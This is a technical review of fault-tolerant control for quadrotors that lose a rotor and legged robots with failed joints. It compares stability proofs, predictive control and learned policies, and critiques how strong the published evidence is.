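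No choice of gains can restore control of the heading, so the matching condition fails for the original reference model. Any controller that keeps the damaged quadrotor flying can perform only part of its original task.

It also has to act quickly. Each rotor on the aircraft that Ke and colleagues flew carries about 1.8 newtons in hover. If one rotor stops instantly and the others do not change, the body tilts by 1 degree in 0.03 seconds, 11 degrees in 0.1 seconds and 45 degrees in 0.2 seconds. After 0.4 seconds it is upside down. An ordinary controller slows the tilt by reducing the thrust of the opposite rotor.

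### A proof that assumes instant detection

Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026), in *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, prove a theorem for a quadrotor that has lost one rotor and must follow a path in space. On a level path, their law uses thrust to hold the height and two torques to control the sideways error and the speed along the path. Thrust changes the vertical acceleration directly. In the authors' simulation, the law makes the height error e obey

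e'' = −2e − 3e'

so the error dies out exponentially. The torques act less directly. A torque has to build up a rotation, then a tilt, and only then does the aircraft accelerate sideways, so the law works with the fourth derivative of the horizontal position. "Quasi-static" means that the controller calculates the thrust from the current state, whereas earlier designs for this task treated thrust and its rate of change as extra states.

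The theorem has three parts. If the aircraft starts close enough to the path, its distance from the path shrinks exponentially. If it starts exactly on the path, with its velocity, acceleration and tilt all consistent with staying there, it never leaves. The spin rate stays bounded, provided the command for motion along the path is bounded. Exponential convergence is a stronger guarantee than MRAC gives, but the controller does not adapt, and it needs the aircraft's mass and inertia and the identity of the failed rotor as inputs.

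Al Lawati and Akhtar assume a reliable failure detector and an instantaneous switch to the three-rotor law. A real detector takes time, and after a delay of 0.03 seconds the aircraft in the calculation above is already rotating at about 68 degrees per second. It therefore no longer meets the starting condition under which it would never leave the path. The guarantee of convergence from nearby states may still apply, but the theorem doesn't specify how near those states must be.

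The theorem also places no upper limit on thrust. On a level path, the law commands a thrust equal to the weight divided by the cosine of the tilt angle. Two opposite rotors on the aircraft of Ke and colleagues can lift about 2.4 times its weight at full power, so beyond a tilt of about 65 degrees the law would command more thrust than they can produce.

The proof also assumes that the spin is slowed by a damping torque proportional to the rotation rate, and that a designer can tune its strength. The three remaining rotors cannot supply this torque in a steady, level spin, because they cannot cancel their own yaw torque. On a real aircraft, the damping would have to come from air resistance.

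The only tests were in Drake, a physics simulator. A 3 kg quadrotor flew a level circle with a 5-metre radius at 1.5 metres per second, lost a rotor after 20 seconds and stayed on the circle. This turn needs a tilt of less than 3 degrees, so the simulation did not test the limits of the theorem's region.

### A proved controller that has flown

Ke and colleagues also proved a stability result and tested their controller outdoors. The controller is passive, meaning that it receives no information about the failure and does not switch to a different control law. Like L1 adaptive control, it estimates a disturbance, here the missing thrust, and adds a filtered correction.

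Write u for the thrust and torques that the rotors actually deliver, and ud for those the controller wants. With the filter's time constant ε, the controller makes u follow

εu' = −N(u − ud)

where N describes how much of each command the remaining rotors can deliver. For an intact aircraft N is 1 in every direction. After one rotor stops, it falls to 0.25 in the worst direction, so the correction there takes four times as long but still arrives.

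A Lyapunov argument then shows that if the gap between u and ud is bounded, the errors in tilt, rotation and vertical speed are eventually bounded too. The theorem takes the bound on the gap as given and requires the aircraft to stay upright. Ke and colleagues count the rotors' thrust limits as part of the disturbance and conclude that saturation does not affect stability. But as with Tiwari's theorem about NASA's neural controller, saturation may make the theorem's assumption impossible to meet.

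Their own results show how weak a guarantee boundedness can be here. They extended the controller to two or three lost rotors, and the extended theorem places no condition on N. Yet they found that the controller cannot stabilise the aircraft after it loses certain pairs of adjacent rotors. In those cases the controller raises the thrust of the rotor that slows the spin, and without enough spin the aircraft cannot steer.

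In the flights, the hovering aircraft recovered from the loss of one rotor using only GPS and its onboard sensors. The rotors briefly reached their thrust limits after this first failure. When holding a position, the aircraft overshot horizontally by up to 10 metres. It also flew with two or three rotors stopped, as long as the first had failed earlier and the aircraft was already spinning.

### Optimising the next second of flight

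Model predictive control uses a model of the aircraft to compare possible sequences of commands over a short period ahead. The controller applies the first command of the best sequence, measures the result and repeats the calculation. It can handle thrust limits by comparing only commands that the rotors can carry out.

Nan, Sun and colleagues (2021) used this method with a one-second prediction in *Nonlinear MPC for Quadrotor Fault-Tolerant Control*. After a failure, the software set the failed rotor's maximum thrust to zero and stopped penalising heading errors. The team simulated 200 starts in which the aircraft was motionless, randomly oriented and had already lost one rotor. The predictive controller recovered from all 200, whereas a conventional nonlinear controller recovered from 85. The 115 starts from which the conventional controller failed to recover were therefore inside the aircraft's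 recoverable set.

The real aircraft recovered even when a rotor stopped while it was upside down at the top of a flip. In the earlier *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure*, Sun, Baert and colleagues (2020) tossed a damaged quadrotor into the air, and their controller recovered it. A quadrotor can clearly recover from being upside down after losing a rotor if it has enough height.

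In the tests by Nan and colleagues, however, the software immediately signalled to the controller which rotor had failed. This was a common shortcut. In *Active fault-tolerant control for quadrotors subjected to a complete rotor failure* (2015), Lu and van Kampen pointed out that previous studies assumed the failure had already been detected, and they added a detector to their own controller.

### Detecting the failure in time

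*Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines predictive control with three ways of detecting a failure. The first compares each motor's measured speed with its commanded speed and reports a failure when the ratio drops to 20%. This misses a lost propeller, because the motor still turns. A second test therefore uses the aircraft's acceleration to estimate each rotor's lost thrust, and reports a failure when the loss exceeds 80% of the rotor's maximum thrust. A rotor normally produces much less than that in hover, so the test probably can't detect a missing propeller until the controller has raised the command to that motor. A third test, used during take-off because there is little time, checks for sudden sideways or rotational acceleration.

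In simulation, the team compared this system with another group's slower detector. They connected both detectors to the same predictive controller, so the results show the effect of the delay fairly directly.

| Situation | Failure | Delay and result, slower detector | Delay and result, new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | Propeller | 0.216 s, all recovered | 0.105 s, all recovered |
| Hovering | Motor | 0.207 s, all recovered | 0.032 s, all recovered |
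| Following a path at 2 m/s | Propeller | 0.253 s, 60% recovered | 0.184 s, 90% recovered |
| Following a path at 2 m/s | Motor | 0.225 s, 70% recovered | 0.028 s, all recovered |
| Taking off | Propeller | 0.195 s, crashed | 0.020 s, recovered |
| Taking off | Motor | 0.190 s, crashed | 0.020 s, recovered |

The deadline therefore depends on the flight condition. A delay of about 0.2 seconds was harmless in hover, led to the loss of roughly a third of flights at 2 metres per second, and was fatal at take-off. The percentages are rough because they come from groups of 20 simulated flights.

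Zhou and colleagues also simulated Ke and colleagues' passive controller during take-off and reported that the quadrotor crashed. It sank only about a quarter of a metre below its starting height, which suggests it might have recovered with a little more room below it.

The team tested the system on a real 1.15 kg quadrotor. While it hovered at 1 metre, someone jammed a propeller by hitting it with a wooden stick. The system detected the failure within about 27 milliseconds. The aircraft dropped to 0.45 metres, then climbed back to 1 metre while spinning about 1.75 times a second. Had it been hovering below about half a metre, it would have hit the ground even with such fast detection. In two other flights, software stopped a motor while the aircraft flew a figure eight at up to 1 metre per second, and it strayed from its path by at most 0.34 metres.

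Once the system detects a failure, it also plans a gentler route. It recalculates how hard the aircraft can accelerate, assuming that the rotor opposite the failed one contributes nothing.

Navigation was difficult because the spin distorts the measurements from LiDAR, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses. The team fitted four small plates to the landing gear to slow the spin and chose a LiDAR that covers every horizontal direction. With one propeller removed, the aircraft flew for 66.7 seconds through a cluttered room while a person moved the obstacles. Its typical tracking error (root mean square) was 8 centimetres. It also flew at 0.8 metres per second through a forest with gaps less than a metre wide, with a typical error of 9 centimetres. These flights show that a damaged quadrotor can navigate, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can survive the first half-second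 after a failure.

Zhou and colleagues describe their method as "proven to prevent loss of flight control". Their evidence is experimental, and they give no stability theorem. They add that the system cannot yet handle the loss of two rotors and that strong wind could degrade it.

### Learned controllers in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. An early example for rotor loss came with the simulator *Flightmare* (2020), whose developers trained a neural network to stabilise a quadrotor on three rotors and left heading and spin out of the reward.

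In *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, Habib, Maqsood and ud Din (2025) tried two methods. The first was a form of dynamic programming that compared the possible actions at each time step and stored the one with the highest reward. The second, deep deterministic policy gradient, trained one network to choose rotor speeds and another to evaluate those choices.

The dynamic programming controller could not hold the aircraft's height at first because the aircraft kept spinning faster. Switching between two rewards solved this. The reward was for holding height when the spin was below 10 radians per second, and for slowing the spin when it was above that. To slow the spin, the controller shut down the two main lifting rotors and briefly ran the one opposite the failed rotor at full speed. The aircraft lost some height each time and then climbed back.

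With this method, the simulated aircraft hovered for 3,000 seconds according to the paper's results, but for 10 minutes according to its conclusion. The neural network needed more than 130,000 training episodes. Under its control, the aircraft hovered for about 170 seconds, but the researchers ended every episode at that point, so it is unknown how long it could have continued.

These conditions were easier than a surprise failure near the ground. The controllers commanded only three rotors from the start, so they never had to detect the failure. It happened at a height of 100 metres, and the aircraft could drift sideways freely. The equations also left out aerodynamic forces on the body. In five further tests, the aircraft started with either a speed of 5 metres per second or a tilt of 20 degrees. It stayed up each time, but it drifted by up to 15 metres, and it fell 10 metres when it started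 with a downward speed.

Habib and colleagues chose dynamic programming partly because its calculation is guaranteed, under suitable conditions, to converge to the best possible total reward. This guarantee does not show that the aircraft stays within any particular distance of its target, as a stability proof would. The researchers left flight tests, and comparisons with conventional or predictive controllers, for later work.

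Other learned controllers have been tested on milder damage. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a controller with a second network that infers changes in the aircraft during flight. It succeeded in 95% of simulated trials, against 86% for existing adaptation methods. But the rotors lost only part of their thrust, so the controller still had some command over all four quantities.

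### Learned controllers on real aircraft

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadrotor with Rotor Failure*, flew a learned controller on a real quadrotor that had completely lost a rotor, and believe they were the first to do so. The controller receives no information about the failure and uses the same network whether the rotor is intact, weakened or stopped.

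A conventional controller sets targets for how the aircraft should tilt, rotate and accelerate, and the network turns these into four thrust commands. The network's 27 inputs include its own previous commands and the measured accelerations. If a rotor has failed, the accelerations no longer match the commands, so the network can infer the failure. Zhou and colleagues use a similar mismatch to detect a missing propeller, but they set the threshold by hand. Chen and colleagues trained part of their network to recognise failures by giving it the correct answers. They also used reinforcement learning and had the network imitate examples of good control.

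Chen and colleagues report that, in simulations and real flights, the learned controller responded faster and held its position better than both the passive controller of Ke and colleagues and leading controllers that rely on a failure detector. They also report that it performed about as well as detector-based controllers that knew of the failure in advance. The comparison covers only the loss of a single rotor. Chen and colleagues left out multiple failures because they are rare and usually happen one after another. The controller of Ke and colleagues, however, has flown with only one rotor left.

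*Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (2025) reports a second real flight test that did not involve lasting damage. Researchers switched off the rotors and let the aircraft fall for one to three seconds. A learned policy then restarted them and recovered in all 13 trials. This is good evidence that a network can recover from violent tumbling, but all four rotors were working during the recovery.

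### Did learned controllers fail where proved ones succeeded?

A learned controller did better than a proved one in the only direct comparison, but the learned controller's developers ran that comparison. The other tests can't be compared directly because researchers used different aircraft, flew them at different heights and gave the controllers different information about the failure.

| Controller | Stability proof | Information about the failure | Tests with a rotor completely lost |
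|---|---|---|---|
| Al Lawati and Akhtar | Exponential convergence near the path | Correct and immediate | Simulation |
| Ke and colleagues | Bounded error, if the command gap is bounded | None | Outdoor flights |
| Nan and colleagues | None | Correct and immediate | Simulation and flights |
| Zhou and colleagues | None | Detected during flight | Simulation and flights |
| Habib and colleagues | None | Known from the start | Simulation |
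| Chen and colleagues | None | None; the network infers it | Simulation and flights |

The evidence better supports dividing the controllers into those that are given the failure information and those that must cope without it. The newest proof and the simulations by Habib and colleagues both assume the controller is given this information. Neither shows that the controller would work despite the delay of a real detector.

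Ke and colleagues describe eight outdoor experiments. Like the five flights with ejected parts, these are too few to rule out a high risk of failure. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in a hundred attempts, a team would need about 299 flights without a failure, under conditions representative of real use.

Such numbers are practical to collect in simulation, and the 200 random starts used by Nan and colleagues are a good model for a fair test. Researchers could give each controller the same aircraft, stop the same rotor at random heights, speeds and tilts, and impose the same delay on every controller that needs a detector. The predictive controller would also be a useful reference. If it recovers from a start where a learned policy fails, the aircraft was recoverable and the policy was at fault.

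## Legged robots with failed joints or lost limbs

A quadrotor that loses a rotor has a fraction of a second to react, whereas a four-legged robot with a failed knee can often limp on its other legs and may survive a fall. But the legged robot has more parts that can fail, since each leg usually has three motors to swing the leg sideways at the hip, swing the thigh forwards and back, and bend the knee. The forces on the body also change abruptly each time a foot lands or lifts off, which makes stability hard to prove. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, call global convergence guarantees "intractable" for such machines under unknown faults. Researchers have instead relied on learned policies, which they judge mainly by how well and how long damaged robots keep walking.

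### How a policy learns to walk

Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained a policy for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. Fifty times a second, a neural network receives the joint angles, the body's tilt and rotation, its own previous command, the nearby terrain heights and the velocity an operator wants. It outputs a stepping frequency and a target angle for each of the 12 joints. An ordinary feedback loop then sets each joint's torque:

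torque = 300 × (target angle − actual angle) − 10 × joint speed

The network starts with random weights, so the simulated robot falls over. The training program runs 8,192 copies of the robot in parallel and gives each one a reward at every step. The largest part of the reward is 2exp(−d²/0.25), where d is the difference in metres per second between the commanded and actual velocity. A perfect match earns 2, and an error of 0.5 metres per second earns about 0.74. Wasted energy, jerky commands, sliding feet and falls reduce the reward. The proximal policy optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly, so that actions that earned more than expected become more likely.

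A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward during training. The robot doesn't use the critic after training, so the critic can receive information that the real robot's sensors can't provide, such as which joint has failed. The training program also varies the robot's mass and the ground's friction, which makes the policy less likely to rely on the details of one simulation. The weights stay fixed after training.

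Training of this kind maximises average reward, so a policy can score well and still fail badly in a rare case. A Lyapunov proof, by contrast, has to hold in every case its model allows.

### Training on simulated faults

The most direct way to prepare a controller for damage is to break the simulated robot during training. In each 20-second episode, Gravina and colleagues' program picks a random joint and a random moment, and from then on scales down that joint's torque by a multiplier. The multiplier starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.0125 whenever the robot follows its commands well despite the fault, so after 20 successes the joint produces no torque. In tests, knee failures were generally the hardest to handle. They often made the robot switch to walking on three legs, whereas a leg with a failed hip motor could still help with balance.

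Exposure to faults may achieve little by itself. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) compared three policies on simulated robots with up to eight weakened joints. The robots included Unitree's Go2, a small quadruped, and the two-legged Cassie. The table gives average total rewards.

| Task | Trained without faults | Trained on weakened joints | Trained on weakened joints, and estimates each joint's strength |
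|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Go2, rough ground | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Cassie, rough ground | 16.9 | 20.6 | 38.3 |

Training on faults can also make a policy perform worse. Jayasinghe and colleagues trained one policy with random faults and another without, then tested both on a simulated runner called HalfCheetah with weakened motors. The fault-trained policy had trained on the same range of severities but scored 3,093, while the other scored 3,612. On a simulated humanoid, the fault-trained policy did better, scoring 11,620 to the other's 8,168. The researchers attribute the HalfCheetah result to a known trade-off, in which a policy that must tolerate many disturbances becomes less responsive to any particular one.

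### Inferring the fault from recent motion

A policy can respond more precisely if it can work out what has broken. The plant from the start of this account, x' = x + 2Lu, shows how recent motion reveals a fault. Rearranging the equation gives

L = (x' − x)/(2u)

If x is 1, the command u is −0.5 and x is rising at 0.75 per second, then L must be 0.25. The calculation needs x', which can be estimated well from two readings of x in quick succession. It fails when u is zero, because a motor's strength can't be measured while it receives no command. Walking keeps most joints moving, so the gait provides much of the excitation that a constant command to an aircraft lacks.

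Gravina and colleagues varied the number of recent observations their network received from one to seven. Going from one to two brought the largest improvement, and longer histories added little. This fits the calculation above, but the observations did not include joint speeds, so the second observation also made it possible to estimate those speeds, which would help an undamaged robot too.

The policy of Zhang and colleagues has a separate network that estimates each joint's remaining strength, from 0 to 1, using the last ten observations and commands. The true strengths are available in simulation, so the network can learn from correct answers. In a further test, a policy that received only one overall damage score achieved 82% of the full version's performance, which suggests that information about which joint is weak improves performance. The comparison in the table is less clear, because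 the policy without the estimator apparently had no ten-step history either, so some of the gain may come from the history alone.

Estimating the fault does not always help. Jayasinghe and colleagues tested a policy that estimates it. With weakened motors, this policy more than doubled HalfCheetah's score, to 7,548, but on the humanoid it scored 5,754, well below the policy trained without faults.

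An estimate can also select a different controller. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) gave a Go2 four small networks, called experts, one each for the undamaged robot, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg and the loss of both hind legs. A detector chose which expert to run. They used separate experts so that one set of weights would not have to encode both a normal trot and the dragging motion of a robot without hind legs.

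The researchers compared this design with a single network on 8,192 simulated robots. The two performed about equally without damage, but the experts earned more reward after one leg failed, and their advantage was largest when both hind legs failed. Even experts with 32 units per layer roughly matched a single network with 128. Together, the four experts have more weights than one network of the same layer size, although only one expert runs at a time. Each expert learns only from robots with its own fault, so the team needed more than 16,384 simulated robots, about 4,096 per condition. Adding more faults would require more robots or more sharing between the experts.

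### Changing the task as well as the gait

When a legged robot uses its arm to reach an object near its front left foot, it leans that way, which puts more weight on that leg even if the leg has failed. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) adds two networks to the controller of a Go2 carrying an arm. One estimates which leg joint has failed, and in a demonstration it found the right joint about 0.05 seconds after each fault. The other changes how far the body leans. When the front left knee had only a quarter of its torque, this network reduced that leg's share of the load from 30% to 20%, and the arm kept its original target. The learned controller can therefore somewhat reduce the demands on a damaged body, which basic MRAC cannot do.

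Zhong and colleagues compared their controller with Robo-Duet, an existing controller that was built for this type of robot but makes no special provision for faults. Each simulated robot had to walk at 0.4 metres per second and then move its arm to a series of targets. The table gives the percentage of robots that stayed up.

| Failed joint | Controller | 10% of torque left | No torque | Joint locked |
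|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front left knee | Robo-Duet | Failed at once | Failed at once | 32% |
| Front left knee | Fault-tolerant | 85% | 67% | 84% |
| Rear left thigh | Robo-Duet | 55% | 42% | 65% |
| Rear left thigh | Fault-tolerant | 95% | 87% | 93% |
| Front left hip | Robo-Duet | 59% | 45% | 74% |
| Front left hip | Fault-tolerant | 96% | 88% | 96% |

Robo-Duet failed immediately with a weak knee but survived about a third of the time with a locked one. A likely reason is that a locked leg can still carry weight, while a weak one folds.

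### Adding corrections to a frozen policy

Jayasinghe and colleagues used a different approach that does not require training with faults. They froze a policy trained on an undamaged robot and added a small correction that learns while the damaged robot moves. The correction depends on how far the joints deviate from a recording of the undamaged robot at the same point in its stride. Like the MRAC law, its learning rule multiplies an error by a signal. The controller limits the size of the correction, fades it out when performance is normal, and blocks it when it opposes the policy's action.

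| Simulated robot | Fault of moderate severity | Frozen policy | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Weaker motors | 3,612 | 7,239 |
| HalfCheetah | Stiffer joints (more damping) | 5,093 | 7,502 |
| HalfCheetah | More ground friction | 11,958 | 19,517 |
| Humanoid | Weaker motors | 8,168 | 13,981 |
| Humanoid | Stiffer joints (more damping) | 10,108 | 15,282 |
| Humanoid | More ground friction | 11,099 | 19,825 |

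These are average rewards over 30 runs. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations above 5,000 for the corrected humanoid.

At some of the most severe fault levels, the corrected policy did worse than the frozen one, both on the humanoid and on a four-legged robot called Ant. The researchers explain that these faults upset the balance of the whole body, which joint-by-joint corrections cannot restore. Copying the healthy robot's joint angles may also be the wrong goal, because a badly damaged robot may need a different gait.

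The limit on the correction does not limit what the robot does, and Jayasinghe and colleagues claim no formal stability guarantee. Suppose the example plant has lost three quarters of its effectiveness, so that L = 0.25, and a frozen policy still applies the healthy gain of −1.5. With a correction c, the plant follows

x' = 0.25x + 0.5c

If the correction c must stay between −0.15 and 0.15, it can bring x back only from values between −0.3 and 0.3. Outside that range, x grows without limit even though c stays small.

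### Searching for a new gait after the damage

When a robot loses a leg, adjusting its old gait may not be enough. Cully and colleagues (2015) had a damaged robot search for a new gait. Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, first builds a large library of behaviours in simulation. After damage, the robot tries a few of them and uses each result to predict which others are worth trying.

Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, tested a descendant of this method on a simulated six-legged robot that had lost a whole leg, lost the lower part of a leg, or had both joints of a leg locked. The robot had 24 candidate gaits and at most ten trials. Each trial began with 0.75 seconds of a new gait, and the robot was not stood back up between trials. Kim's method ranks gaits by their predicted performance over a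 longer run, with a penalty for uncertain predictions.

The test covered 36 combinations of damage, ground friction and timing, each with three sets of candidate gaits, for a total of 108 tasks. Kim scored the chosen gait from 0 to 1 for speed, straightness, energy use and stability, and counted 0.05 or less as a low-quality failure. Such failures were 27.8 percentage points less common than with a search modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error, and the average score was 0.106 higher.

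Kim's method had a smaller advantage over keeping the old gait, reducing failures by 17.6 points and raising the average score by 0.086. By subtraction, the rival search failed about 10 points more often than no search. The rival was also at a disadvantage because its predictions, unlike Kim's, didn't account for the type and location of the damage.

Scores stayed low when the robot had lost all or part of a leg. In 50 of those 72 tasks, the search ended after one trial. Under Kim's rules, the search stops this early only when the current gait scores below 0.35, so it ended because the robot was walking badly. The method worked better with locked joints, where it ran four trials on average.

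### What the teams tried on real robots

| Study | Simulated tests | Tests on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,716 combinations of weakened joints, including tests on a robot arm | None |
| Jayasinghe and colleagues | 30 runs per fault | None |
| Kim | 108 tasks | None |
| Gravina and colleagues | 1,024 robots per trained policy | Walking on flat ground, number of trials not given |
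| Turrisi and colleagues | 8,192 robots | One sequence over rocks and flat ground |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1,000 randomised trials | 180 trials, none with a rival controller |

The only hardware comparison between controllers comes from Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topology*. They disabled a Go2's right rear knee and commanded it to walk at 1 metre per second. They gave each of seven policies only two trials, to limit damage to the robot, and reported only the trial in which it survived longer. Their own policy had the smallest average velocity error, 0.41 metres per second, compared with 1.20 for a standard policy. Reporting the better of two trials makes an unreliable policy look better than it is, because a policy that succeeds half the time has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts.

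Zhong and colleagues ran by far the most hardware trials. Their robot picked an object up from the floor and placed it on a table 50, 75 or 90 centimetres high, with 20 trials for each height and type of fault.

| Fault | Stayed up | Placed the object |
|---|---|---|
| Joint partly weakened | 59 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Joint without torque | 55 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Joint locked | 50 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

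These results show that the controller works outside the simulator. However, Robo-Duet was not tested on the same robot, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the fault-tolerant parts.

### Faults outside the training set

A learned controller can fail in several ways when its training did not cover a fault. The fault estimator may have no suitable output for the fault. The detector of Turrisi and colleagues chooses from a fixed list of conditions, so a robot that lost one front and one hind leg would run an expert trained for some other condition. Even if the estimator identifies the right joint, the policy's learned response may not suit the new kind of fault. The damage may also have put the robot outside its recoverable set, in which case no policy could help.

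Faults with the same name can differ physically. Gravina and colleagues and Wei and colleagues disable a joint by removing its torque, so it swings freely. On the Go2 and Cassie, Zhang and colleagues instead shrink the policy's target angle:

target = default angle + strength × (offset chosen by the policy)

At a strength of zero, the feedback loop still drives the joint towards its default angle. A "fully disabled" knee in these tests is therefore stiff, so good results with it are weak evidence that a robot can cope with a knee that has lost power. Robo-Duet's results show that the difference between limp and locked knees can be large.

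Zhong and colleagues' locked-joint results are the best evidence that success can carry over to faults outside training. They write in the main text that they trained the policy "exclusively" on weakened joints, although an appendix has "primarily". In simulation, the policy survived 91% of locked-joint faults on average, about the same as with joints at 10% of their torque. But Robo-Duet, which had no fault training, also did better with locked joints than with weakened ones, so locked joints were probably the easier fault. A baseline without fault training is useful in such a test because it shows how hard the fault is.

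Jayasinghe and colleagues report the opposite outcome. They let HalfCheetah run normally for a while, then introduced a structural disturbance unlike any in training. Both fault-trained policies' performance collapsed, while the frozen policy with its online correction recovered much of its normal performance.

Success on trained faults is therefore some evidence of how a controller will handle a new fault, if the new fault affects the robot's motion in a similar way. That similarity depends on the robot's physics and can't be inferred from a high score on the trained faults. Wei and colleagues trained on the loss of one joint's torque at a time, and they state that their experiments do not establish robustness to simultaneous faults or other kinds of failure.

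### Why a success rate is not a guarantee

A success rate is an average over the faults a tester happened to sample, while a guarantee covers every fault in a stated set. The example plant with the fixed gain of −1.5 is guaranteed to be stable for every L above one third and unstable for every L below it. A tester who samples L evenly between 0 and 1 will measure a success rate of 67%, and one who samples evenly between 0.3 and 1 will measure 95%. The controller is the same in both tests, and neither percentage shows that the boundary is at one third.

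Real faults may also be most common in the joints a controller handles worst. When the failed joint had no torque, the controller of Zhong and colleagues survived an average of 81% of the time across six representative joints, but 68% across the two knees in that group. If heavily loaded knees fail most often in service, 68% is the better forecast of survival.

Even a large test set can leave most combinations of joint faults untried. Zhang and colleagues tested each Go2 and Cassie task on 1,840 combinations of one to eight weakened joints, including all 48 single-joint cases. With 12 joints and four levels of weakness, there are about 50 million possible combinations, so they tried roughly one in 27,000. Their policy, which estimates joint strength, beat the one trained without faults in 94.3% of the Go2 combinations and 84.2% of the Cassie ones. It brought no improvement in the remaining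 Cassie cases, about 580 over the two tasks, and nobody can tell from the percentage which untested combinations would give the same result.

Robotics papers sometimes present a measured success rate as a guarantee. After 14 of 20 robots with a locked joint stayed up at the highest table, Zhong and colleagues wrote that their framework "guarantees a 70% survival rate". With only 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 46% to 88%.

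A success rate can also hide differences between policies from the same training method. Wei and colleagues trained five policies with each method, using different random seeds. For one method, three of the five policies made all 16 simulated robots fall within about a second in a test without faults. The researchers left those three out of the method's fault scores. A user will deploy one policy, so the tests have to cover that specific policy.

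Even if a robot has only 12 joints that can each fail in one way, there are infinitely many cases to test, because each failure can happen at any point in a stride, at any speed and on any ground. Testing therefore can't establish a guarantee, as it could if the set of cases were small and finite.

Wei and colleagues built their network so that a mirror-image history of observations always produces exactly the mirror-image command, even for inputs that never came up in training. If the robot is symmetrical and the ground and commands are mirrored too, the policy's response to a failed right knee must mirror its response to a failed left one, so a tester needs to examine only six of the 12 joints. This does not guarantee that the robot stays up, because a policy that falls when the left knee fails will also fall, in the opposite direction, when the right knee fails.

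## Learned components inside a proved adaptive loop

A policy trained on simulated faults can keep a damaged robot walking, but we can't tell from its success rate which faults the robot will survive. Some researchers have instead kept an adaptive law that has a stability proof and used learning for something the proof leaves open, such as where an aircraft should go or what forces act on it. How much of the proof still applies depends on where the learned part is in the loop.

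### A policy that flies a simulated healthy aircraft

*Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) puts a learned policy in an outer loop and an adaptive controller in an inner one. In the outer loop, the policy flies a simulation of the undamaged aircraft, the same simulation it was trained on. The inner loop makes the real aircraft follow the simulated one, so the simulation takes the place of MRAC's reference model.

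For the example plant, x' = x + 2Lu, the simulated aircraft is

xr' = xr + 2ur, with ur = π(xr)

where π is the policy. Write e = x − xr for the tracking error. A version of the controller with a single adaptive gain k is

u = kφ, with φ = ur − 1.5e

The fixed number −1.5 makes errors die out, and the ideal gain is k* = 1/L. Before the damage k is 1 and e is 0, so the plant receives exactly the command that the policy chose. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

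e' = −2e + 2L(k − k*)φ

With the law k' = −gφe and V = ½e² + (L/g)(k − k*)², the terms cancel as they did in MRAC and leave V' = −2e².

This argument holds however the network computes ur. The network receives only xr, never the real state x, so damage cannot expose it to states that were absent from its training. But the network also gets no information about the damage, so it keeps commanding the manoeuvres of a healthy aircraft.

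When L drops from 1 to 0.25, the error cannot exceed 2.1 at g = 1, compared with 3.8 for the MRAC design at the start. The bound is tighter because this controller assumes the plant's own dynamics are known and has only one gain to correct. If damage also changed those dynamics, the controller would need more adaptive gains.

Annaswamy and colleagues use a law with two stages:

z' = −γφe

k' = −β(k − z)(1 + μφ²)

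The intermediate value z accumulates the corrections, and k follows it. This resembles the momentum that speeds up some machine-learning algorithms. For the example plant with μ = 2γ/β, a Lyapunov function with an extra term for k − z gives V' ≤ −e² − (2Lβ/γ)(k − z)² for any L up to 1, so the proof still works.

### The assumptions and the input limits

The general theorem states that all signals stay bounded from any starting state of the real plant and that e tends to zero. It has four assumptions:

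- Any nonlinear forces depend only on the state and act in directions that the commands can cancel.
- The policy keeps the simulated aircraft within a known distance of its target, if it starts close enough.
- The nonlinear forces are a weighted sum of known functions, with unknown weights.
- The matrix that describes the remaining control effectiveness is symmetric and positive definite, which rules out the complete loss of an actuator.

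Only the second assumption concerns the learned policy. It is about an undamaged aircraft in a simulator, so engineers can test it as often as they like before the first flight. It is still an assumption because the algorithm that trained the policy in the experiments does not guarantee it.

Another theorem covers the case where commands are limited in size but not in how fast they can change. The controller corrects its adaptation for the limit in much the same way as Gaudio and colleagues' controller. Boundedness again holds from every starting state only if the plant is stable without control.

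As printed, the theorem also states that the error goes to zero when the plant is stable by itself, which cannot be true in general. A counterexample is x' = −x + 2Lu, with u between −1 and 1 and a policy that holds the simulated plant at xr = 1. Once L is 0.25, no allowed command can hold x above 0.5, so the error stays at 0.5 or more.

### Landing with a weakened propeller

The researchers tested the design on a simulated quadrotor that had to land on a moving platform. Within ten seconds, it had to come within 5 centimetres of the platform vertically and 25 centimetres horizontally, while moving slowly and staying nearly level. In one set of tests, the fourth propeller suddenly lost part of its thrust. They compared their design with the policy alone and with meta-learning, in which training also prepares a network to adjust itself to new conditions.

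| Thrust lost by one propeller | Policy alone | Meta-learned policy | Policy with adaptive inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| 10% | 74% | 78% | 88% |
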